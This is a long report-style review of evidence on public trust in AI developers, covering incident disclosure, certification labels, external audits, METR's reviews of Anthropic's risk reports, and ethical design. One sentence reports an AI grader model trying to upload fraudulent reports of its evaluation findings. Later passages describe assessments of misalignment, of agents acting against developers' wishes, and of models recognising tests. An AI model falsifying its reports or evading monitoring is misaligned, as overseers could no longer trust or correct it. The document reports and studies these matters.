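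In late September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). A few days later the company apologised, admitted that it should have handled its response better, and offered a task force with Australian experts. Albanese then described it as "constructive and open", according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable", but accepted that its direct effects had been minor.

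His government's plans suggest that the apology carried little weight. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a direct response to the breach. Australia decided to rely less on AI companies' word and more on checks. This doesn't prove that ministers lost trust because of the delay. A prompt report of the same breach might have led to the same law, and a government can want inspections of a company it trusts.

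OpenAI also promised in its apology to do better. A week later, on 6 October, one of the models OpenAI uses as automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and it was a different kind of failure from the Medicare breach. But if the public treats every new incident as a broken promise, as participants in the robot studies seem to have done, frequent reporting could undo the benefit of the apology.

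### What polls can show

Polls provide only indirect evidence of how these events affected trust. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. Opinion of AI improved in the same period that OpenAI began publishing its incidents and the Medicare breach became news. This improvement can't be attributed to openness, because the question was about AI in general, many respondents had probably never heard of the reports, and the news that month included many other stories about AI.

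Opinion of the companies was already poor. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Four days later, Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand* reported that Australians' distrust of brands such as OpenAI was still growing, weeks before the breach became public. If distrust has risen further since then, some of the rise may be part of that trend.

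YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), which polled Americans in November, comes closer to measuring trust in developers. But the poll was taken only after the disclosures, so it cannot show whether trust changed, and it groups together the leaders of several companies with very different records. None of these polls measures how OpenAI's reports affected trust in OpenAI.

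Even a poll of the same Australians before and after September could not separate the effects of the breach, the delay and the disclosure, because the public learned of all three at about the same time. Researchers could separate them in an experiment by describing the same invented breach to three randomly chosen groups. One group would read that the company reported the breach within days, another that it reported it after three months, and the third that it stayed silent until a journalist exposed it. A fourth group would read about no breach. Asking about trust in the product and trust in the company separately would show whether a prompt report protects trust in the company even when it reduces trust in the product.

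## Certification labels and seals

A certification label, or seal, lets people rely on an outside auditor, whereas readers of an incident report have to take the company's word for what happened. Experiments have had mixed results on whether labels raise trust in AI systems. In the studies that found large gains, participants knew little about the system except that experts had approved it. In one experiment, the gain faded once people had used the system.

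### How a label is meant to work

A certification label shows buyers that a product has passed an audit of things they cannot check themselves. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used the Digital Trust Label, developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, to study reactions to AI. A company that wants the label for its chatbot volunteers for an audit against 35 criteria: twelve on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on the fair treatment of users. For example, the company must encrypt data in transit and must not set prices according to what it knows about each user.

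Outside auditors report on every criterion, and a separate committee of auditing experts checks their report. The company must fix any faults they find before it can display the label. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

Buyers see only a logo and the names of the four categories, and few could judge the encryption themselves. Scharowski and colleagues describe the certifier as a "trust surrogate", meaning that buyers who cannot judge the product trust the institution behind the label instead. If that is right, a label could persuade people to use a chatbot without improving their opinion of its developer.

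### The condition a label must meet

Signalling theory, which comes from economics, deals with sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. Sellers of bad products can make the same claims as sellers of good ones, so buyers can't tell them apart by their claims. A signal solves this problem if sending it costs the seller of a good product less than the signal is worth, and the seller of a bad product more than it is worth.

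Suppose a label would bring any developer £100,000 in extra profit. A developer with a sound product spends £40,000 on the audit and a few small repairs. A developer with an unsound product would have to spend £150,000 rebuilding it to pass. Only the first developer applies, so buyers are right to trust the label. If a careless auditor would pass the unsound product for £60,000, both developers apply and buyers learn nothing from the label. If making the unsound product sound cost only £90,000, both would also apply, but both products would then be sound.

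A high fee is not enough to make a seal a reliable sign of quality. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual cost of a web seal, which certifies a website's privacy or security, at between $2,500 and $75,000 a year. A large company with a poor product can afford that more easily than a small company with a good one. A seal has to be hard for a bad product to obtain, whatever the size of the company.

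The US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, which sold a well-known privacy seal, $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites display the seal without adequate checks. A theoretical paper, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, explains why a certifier might be lax. A stricter certifier attracts sellers of good products but can put off sellers of bad ones, who also pay fees. A certifier with no competitors may therefore profit most from a middling reputation for accuracy. Competition improves accuracy when each seller buys one certificate, but may reduce it when sellers collect several.

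### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, with quotas to match the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same two systems again as if they had earned the label.

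Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes case and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes case. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points. The researchers report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which they calculated by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. This gives larger effect sizes than dividing by the standard deviation of the first ratings, because the changes varied less than the ratings did. The second method allows a fairer comparison with other studies and puts the gains in trust at 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations, a little smaller than the effect of explanations in the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis.

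No group rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the rise in ratings could come from rating them a second time. Before the second rating, participants were also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision. The 71 per cent who said yes may then have felt bound to give higher ratings.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to some people and not to others. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying to a company whose AI system, MyJob, decides who gets an interview. Some of them saw an invented label for trustworthy AI and an explanation of it. Participants then rated the system on seven-point scales for cognitive trust, which here means belief in its competence, and affective trust, which means belief in its goodwill and integrity.

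In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points and affective trust by 0.84. In the second, with 232 people, the same label in the same scenario raised them by 2.06 and 1.53. A fuller version, listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group, raised them by 2.63 and 1.97.

An effect that doubles between two nearly identical experiments probably depends heavily on who takes part. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages. Most participants lived in Germany, and the average age was about 28. It is hard to believe that a logo and a short text would produce a gain of two points on a seven-point scale among the general public.

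The third experiment is more convincing. It had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those who saw the fuller label rated the system's competence at 5.06, compared with 4.27 among those who did not. That gap was 0.66 standard deviations, and the gap for goodwill and integrity was 0.81 standard deviations. Intention to use the system differed less, at 4.04 compared with 3.40.

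Even this comparison favours the label, because everyone read that some AI systems have a certification label, and people in the comparison group then read that theirs had not received one. Some of the gap may therefore be a penalty for lacking a label. Such a penalty can't explain the results of the first two experiments, where only the people who saw the label read about it.

### What a label does to products without one

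The British participants each rated two systems. People who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen only unlabelled systems. They also had a lower intention to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). Ratings of goodwill and integrity differed by 0.13, which could be chance. The drop in perceived competence for the unlabelled system was a little over a third of the gain for the labelled one.

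Whether an unlabelled product deserves less trust depends on how many developers apply for the label. Suppose that half of 100 products are sound, and that an auditor passes 90 per cent of the sound products and 10 per cent of the unsound ones.

| | Every developer applies | One developer in five applies, whatever the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the label | 50 | 10 |
| Share of those that are sound | 90% | 90% |
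| Products without the label | 50 | 90 |
| Share of those that are sound | 10% | 46% |

The absence of a label is a good reason to avoid a product when every developer applies for one, but almost no reason for doubt when few do. In the second case, buyers who mark down unlabelled products are unfair to many honest developers. De Almeida and colleagues make a similar point about certification that is slow or biased.

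The loss may be smaller outside an experiment, because products rarely carry a notice saying they have no certificate, and many buyers will not notice a missing logo.

### Experiments in which labels made no difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran a preregistered online study and found that seals for AI systems generally did not affect trust. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the idea that a certifier checks the system on the user's behalf, which helps only if the user trusts the certifier. But people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general, which could explain part of the effect. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found that consumers approve most of governments as certifiers and prefer non-profit bodies to commercial ones.

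Participants in the seal study most wanted a seal for formal verification, which was also the kind they understood least. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases that testers try. A developer might prove, for example, that an automated investment adviser will recommend a low-risk portfolio to every customer who says they dislike risk, whatever their other answers. The proof would cover only that property, so it would not guarantee a profit.

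In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mathematical proof that a program works correctly raises trust in it. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them. For three groups, the adviser was a program called FinBot. The first group read nothing about quality checks, the second read that FinBot was certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, and the third read that it had been mathematically proven to work correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

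| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in trust and money between the three versions of FinBot. The sample was large enough to narrow the plausible effect of the certificate on trust to between about −0.36 and 0.13 standard deviations, which excludes gains as large as those in the Swiss survey. The proof did make people feel they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked and what it could do (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 with no information).

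The adviser's investment results affected trust far more. Half of the participants then read that their adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations between the two groups, even though the text partly attributed the results to the market. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than a few good years.

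*Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) compared a seal with explanations. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 436 people used an AI system that recommended breakfasts, then saw an explanation of how it worked, a seal, both or neither. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 with neither. People who saw explanations scored 0.62 points higher than those who saw neither on an 11-point test of facts about the system, but they did not trust it significantly more. People who saw both scored highest, at 8.75, but their trust did not rise significantly either.

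### Certified systems in use

Most of these participants judged a system from a description, but in an experiment that Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues presented in April 2026, 644 people used an AI that helped them identify bacterial infestations. Another consultancy summary, OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, reports that before using the system, people who had learned it was certified trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less inclined to be vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87).

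After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. The certificate had also raised people's expectations, so a certified system that performed badly fell further short of them than an uncertified one did, and this reduced trust.

The certificate's one lasting benefit was that people using an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if they knew it was certified. This does not mean they were better at rejecting wrong advice.

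A label may help a developer most with customers who have not yet tried the product. People who use a chatbot every day already have their own evidence about its answers, but they can't see how it stores their data, so they could still learn something new from a label on data protection.

Buyers may also expect more from a label than it covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which consumers took WebTrust, a seal that certified online shops' business and security practices, as a sign of better products. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed saw a similar risk with AI. They feared that the Digital Trust Label could lead to "blind trust" because it has no criterion for how often a system is right.

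The label's wording was also a problem. Eleven of the 12 participants roughly understood what "security" covered, but only two roughly understood "fair user interaction". In the larger survey, 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table puts the effects on one scale.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers compared | Effect on trust, in standard deviations |
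|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | The same people before and after learning of a real label | 0.30 (high stakes), 0.27 (low stakes) |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 in two main groups | An invented label and a statement that the system had none | 0.66 (competence), 0.81 (goodwill and integrity) |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 in four groups | A TÜV certificate and no information | −0.12 |
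| Tausch and colleagues | The same 520 | A mathematical proof and no information | −0.13 |
| Szymczyk and colleagues | 436 in four groups | A new seal and no seal | −0.04 |

In the Swiss study, the same people rated a system twice, which may have inflated the result. This can't explain the conflict, though, because the largest effects come from experiments with separate groups.

The stakes do not explain why labels raised trust in some experiments and not in others. People in the Swiss survey were more likely to want a label when the stakes were high, but the gains in trust at high and low stakes were almost equal once put on the same scale. There was also no reliable difference in the British experiment, where the label raised perceived competence by 0.77 points for music recommendations and 0.81 for job applications. The two experiments without an effect also differed in stakes, since one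 involved €100,000 and the other breakfast. All the stakes were imaginary, however, and people with their own money at risk might pay more attention to a certificate.

Most Germans know TÜV, so the TÜV result shows that a well-known issuer does not guarantee an effect. De Almeida and colleagues and Szymczyk and colleagues both used marks that participants had never seen, and only one raised trust. The British participants may have trusted an unknown issuer because the text described a specialised foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from the European Commission's expert group. Such a description may do more for trust than being well known for inspecting cars.

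The wording of the texts fits the results better. The British participants read that a labelled system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and then had to say whether they trusted it. The text about FinBot's certificate included a warning that the certificate did not ensure that the program worked correctly, and the text about the proof also had a caveat. These warnings were accurate, and any honest label has similar limits. A company that states the limits clearly may lose much of the gain in trust. None of the experiments tested this, but a study could easily do so by showing people the same label with and without the warning.

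Participants also differed in how much else they knew about the systems. FinBot's customers went through a simulated interview and saw a proposed portfolio, and the breakfast group had used the system before the seal appeared. Applicants to MyJob had little more than a short description. If people use labels to fill gaps in their knowledge, a label should matter less as they learn more, as it did among the people identifying bacteria.

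Tausch and colleagues also mention the possibility, taken from research on web seals by Adam and colleagues, that seals raise trust only up to a point and so do nothing for a system that people already trust. This could explain the breakfast result if its trust scale ran from 1 to 5, but average trust in FinBot was close to the middle of its scale and had plenty of room to rise.

### When a seal makes people suspicious

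A label can also do harm. Lins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 757 people on scepticism about web seals, which they define as doubting both what a seal promises and the authority that issued it. They studied the doubts that a particular seal provokes, rather than a general tendency to doubt, which a company can do little about.

People became sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical participants were more likely to think that the website's provider was trying to manipulate them, and they mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. The seals were not for AI, but the study is directly relevant to companies because it measured mistrust of the provider, whereas the AI experiments mainly report trust in the system. An AI developer that displays a dubious seal could therefore damage its own reputation as well as its product's.

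Lins and colleagues use "mistrust" for doubt that makes people more watchful, and "distrust" for a settled belief that someone will behave badly. A mistrustful customer may still change their mind. Their doubt is well founded if the certifier has been careless, as TRUSTe was.

Some websites copy seals they have not earned. Copying a logo is free, so once copies are common, a seal is no longer a reliable signal, however strict the auditors are. A European consumer network has complained that people have few ways to check whether a seal is genuine. Certifiers could make copying less useful by keeping a public register of certified products.

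Too many genuine labels could cause similar trouble. One of the Swiss interviewees said that organic food now had 20 labels and that consumers could hardly tell them apart. If the same happens with AI, a developer that fails one audit could look for an easier one, and few buyers would know the difference between the two labels.

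## External audits and who carries them out

A certification label shows only that a company passed an audit. The auditor can reach a more qualified conclusion, for instance that the company is probably right but has not shown why. Americans strongly support independent checks on AI developers, and in one experiment people rewarded firms for having them. Researchers know much less about how people react to a critical audit, or whether they can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

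### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as false medical information; theft of models or user data; and wider social harms, such as addiction to AI.

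*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines how the company manages risk and quality. A security audit examines how well it protects its computers, buildings and information. A model audit tests the model with standard sets of questions, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and studies of its effects on people.

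A company can pass one of these audits and fail another. For example, its chatbot may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack while the company stores the model where a thief could copy it. A hospital that wants to use the chatbot to sort emergency patients also needs an audit of that use, because the developer may never have tested the chatbot for that purpose.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at systems that a company uses only internally, since these can do harm without reaching a customer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did a pilot of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes.

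Auditors' findings depend on what the company lets them see. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer does. With white-box access, they can examine its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues add access to training and governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff.

One proposed scale has four levels of audit assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so today even a good audit leaves some room for deception.

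Much of the material auditors need is confidential, and some of it would help criminals or competitors if published, so Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing information cannot by itself produce well-calibrated trust in the most advanced developers. An audit, like a certification label, requires the public to trust whoever issued it. People also need to know how old the audit is. A change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state their assumptions and withdraw a finding when those assumptions no longer hold.

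### Self-audits, commissioned audits and government audits

A developer's own staff know the system well and can correct faults before release. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent. An outside auditor hired by the developer has less reason to hide bad news but may want to be hired again. A government auditor does not need the developer's business but may lack the skills or staff to test an advanced model.

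Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checks were expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

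Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's workings. Private firms could handle governance and security audits under public supervision. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public auditors. The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether the audits worked.

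Customers learn little from the word "audited" alone. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involves auditing algorithms. It concluded that claims of an audit are hard to verify because the field lacks widely used standards and a clear definition of an audit.

### Whether audits raise trust in a developer

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) assumes that a successful audit raises investors' confidence and stakeholders' trust. The most direct test is a survey experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a conference in 2026. Researchers gave participants information about AI audits and used a conjoint design to measure how much audits mattered to them. Participants rewarded firms for performing audits, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

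This is valuable evidence because participants were judging firms, whereas most research on certification labels measures trust in a product. But only the abstract is public, and it contains no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the reward was or how much worse self-audits did. It is also unclear whether the reward was trust, purchases or something else. The abstract does not distinguish auditors hired by the company from government inspectors.

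Outside an experiment, firms can earn this reward only if people know about the audit, and many of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed did not know whether their AI tool had been audited.

### Whom people trust to check AI

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Seventy-eight per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, including 48 per cent who gave it a 10.

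The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the listed institutions, partnerships between several countries or between government and business were the most popular. Private firms and the US government received moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret these answers as views on oversight, but operating a system is a different job from inspecting it. Airlines fly planes and regulators check them, and many people may want a similar division for AI. The researchers also treat "none of the above" as no opinion, although some respondents may have distrusted everyone on the list.

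People who placed more importance on monitoring were less inclined to leave powerful AI to companies. Each extra point of importance on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" by about 0.91, compared with about 1.12 for the US government and about 1.23 for a multinational partnership.

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The other 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

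Among people who had an opinion, the government led by about two to one. The poll did not offer an independent auditor as a choice, so neither figure measures trust in one. In the same poll, 89 per cent supported compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share supported compulsory publication of safety tests. These high, equal figures may mean that people want both, or that people readily agree to any safety rule when the question mentions no drawbacks.

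Only 9 per cent of people thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. People could likewise suspect an auditor of mainly serving the company that picked it.

### What experiments on election audits found

Researchers know more about public reactions to election audits, in which officials recount a sample of ballots to check the result. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran preregistered experiments with 2,000 Americans. In one, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two other groups read the same and were also told that the audit had found a difference in the total vote, of 0.02 per cent for one group and 1 per cent for the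 other.

Learning only that an audit had confirmed the outcome did not raise confidence. The two groups that saw a figure for the error were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, by 0.060 for the smaller error and 0.055 for one fifty times larger. The information accounted for only about 0.6 per cent of the differences between people's answers, and it did not reliably raise confidence that the election was accurate and secure.

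In a conjoint experiment, participants chose which of two counties had the more reliable election result, with features of the audits varied at random. Publishing the audit's findings raised confidence the most, and keeping them from the public lowered it the most. Confidence also rose when the audit covered 10 per cent of the votes instead of 1 per cent, and when an outside contractor carried it out. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots had no consistent effect.

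Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials run an audit matters more than what it finds, unless it finds exceptionally large errors. If the same holds for AI, a developer risks more by keeping an audit secret than by publishing one with a few criticisms.

Republicans and Independents favoured outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this partisan split to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 election. Outside auditors can therefore lose credibility because of who hired them.

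A second survey experiment, described in *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, showed some people a picture summarising a real audit and others a picture about recycling. The audit pictures raised confidence in elections in the place audited, but apparently not elsewhere. By analogy, an audit of one AI developer might not raise trust in its competitors.

AI audits are only partly comparable to election audits. An election audit checks a total that anyone can understand, and officials can often show their evidence. *Election Transparency* (Case, Atkeson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida project that puts ballot images online together with the audit results. AI auditors have no agreed total to check, and developers will rarely let them publish everything they saw.

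### When the company chooses its auditor

Voters in these experiments could see that an auditor came from outside, but outside auditors may still be lenient. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports an experiment on audits of suppliers' social responsibility. The experiment gave participants real incentives and varied whether the supplier chose the auditor, paid the auditor, or both.

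Auditors reported more leniently when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence pointed to poor practices. Auditors whom the supplier had paid but not chosen were no more lenient than others. The lenient auditors did not have a better opinion of the supplier, and seem instead to have been returning a favour.

This last finding means that expertise alone would not solve the problem, because the auditors understood the evidence and softened their reports anyway. It also suggests a simple remedy, in which the developer still pays for audits but a regulator or an independent body assigns the auditor. However, the experiment concerned supply chains, and a contract to audit an AI developer may be worth far more to the auditor than anything at stake in the experiment.

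Brundage and colleagues recommend other safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. As with labels, these safeguards would affect trust only if the public noticed the difference between strict and lenient auditors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

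METR's work on Anthropic shows how these problems arise in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, is a self-assessment. In one section, the company argues that misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend, poses little risk of catastrophic harm. It says that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes. It also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

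Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

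They also drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgment, although the unpublished examples made it harsher.

The reviewers relied on Anthropic's account because they had only its internal report to work from. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even so, a right of veto slightly weakens every published review as evidence, because the public never learns of the reviews a company has blocked.

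METR had reached another critical verdict in the spring, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the part of Anthropic's February report on the danger that AI could automate research. METR (2026) posted the review in May, also published an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject.

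| Date in 2026 | Subject | What METR used | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | February report, automated research | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
| October | August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the case for this was inadequate |
| November | August report, automated research | A private version and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

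The terms of METR's work changed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

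Anthropic still controls much of the evidence. Before METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of most audits learn less than this, but in the election experiments, publishing the findings raised confidence most, and a list of missing evidence may not have the same effect.

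In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only powers that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with a close personal relationship to a client would normally have to step aside.

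METR's three verdicts do not seem lenient. But the supplier experiment suggests that leniency comes from a sense of obligation, which personal ties could also create. Nobody knows what an auditor without such ties would have written.

### What a mixed verdict should do to trust

The October review contains new information about both the models and the company, and each should affect trust differently. Suppose that, after reading Anthropic's own report, someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the risk is low, and METR then agrees that it is low. If METR would agree in 95 per cent of cases where the risk was low and 10 per cent of cases where it was high, that person should now be 97 per cent confident that the risk is low.

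METR doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk, and METR's reviewers had only that report to work from. If they would have agreed with the report in 60 per cent of the cases where the risk was high, their agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to 86 per cent. It is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the headline implies.

The review also gives readers reason to think less of Anthropic's ability to assess its own models, since experts found its argument inadequate. Opinions of its integrity could reasonably go up, because it let critics publish when it could have stopped them, or down, because its public report made the monitoring look stronger than it was. A questionnaire that averaged these judgements might show no change in trust, even though people had learned a good deal from the review.

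Nobody seems to have measured how the public reacted to METR's reviews, or to any mixed verdict on an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from the election experiments, in which audits found errors but still confirmed the winner. METR's criticism was more fundamental. An election auditor making a similar criticism would say that the right candidate probably won, but doubt that the count would have shown it if the other candidate had. No experiment here tested how people react to that kind of verdict.

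Most people would also learn of the verdict from a short summary. Mowshowitz's (2026) newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is fair, but a reader who remembers only half of it will gain or lose trust in Anthropic depending on which half.

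## Ethical design, fairness and public participation

A company that promises ethical design claims that it built good values into its products from the start and therefore deserves trust. Few experiments have tested whether such promises raise trust in the company itself. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which can show a link between ethics and trust even where there is none.

### What companies mean by ethical design

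Companies use "ethical design" to mean publishing principles, doing technical work on fairness, privacy and safety, or consulting the people a system affects. A lender could do any of these without the others. It could publish a promise to treat applicants fairly, test whether its scoring system rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another, or ask rejected applicants what the system should consider.

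Published principles could raise trust by persuading people of the lender's integrity, but only if people read and believe them. Technical work may raise trust without publicity, because people can come to trust a lender that treats them well without knowing why it does. Consultation lets participants see for themselves whether the lender listens, and it may reassure others who hear about it.

Mehrotra and colleagues use a framework that separates the values designers intend, the values they build into a system and the values the system realises in use. Published principles describe only the intended values. A lender might intend to be fair and build in a fairness test, yet still treat people unfairly because the test relied on ten-year-old data.

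Fairness is also hard to promise because it has several meanings. Suppose 100 people from Northside and 100 from Southside apply for loans, and 60 of the Northside applicants and 40 of the Southside applicants would repay. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and so would approve the two districts at different rates. To approve 50 from each district, the lender would have to refuse ten Northside applicants who would have repaid and lend to ten Southside applicants who would not. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) point out in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that technical work alone cannot settle such trade-offs. A lender that truthfully calls its system fair may therefore gain the trust of one district and lose that of the other.

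### What the guidance promises and what companies do

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, but excluded guidance written by private companies. It recorded the benefits each organisation expected from involving stakeholders in AI development, then estimated how far current commercial practice could deliver them.

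| Expected benefit | Organisations expecting it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Giving affected people more power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use a system | 26 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, with limited scope |

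Sixteen organisations present participation as a route to public trust. Data & Society, an American research institute, gives the reason most plainly: "people trust processes they understand and influence". Some of the guidance also suggests that people who learn what AI can and cannot do will be better at judging how much to trust it.

Kallina and colleagues did not record whether the documents cite evidence for these claims, so their study cannot show how many of the 16 organisations had such evidence. None of the passages they quote on trust refers to a test of the claims.

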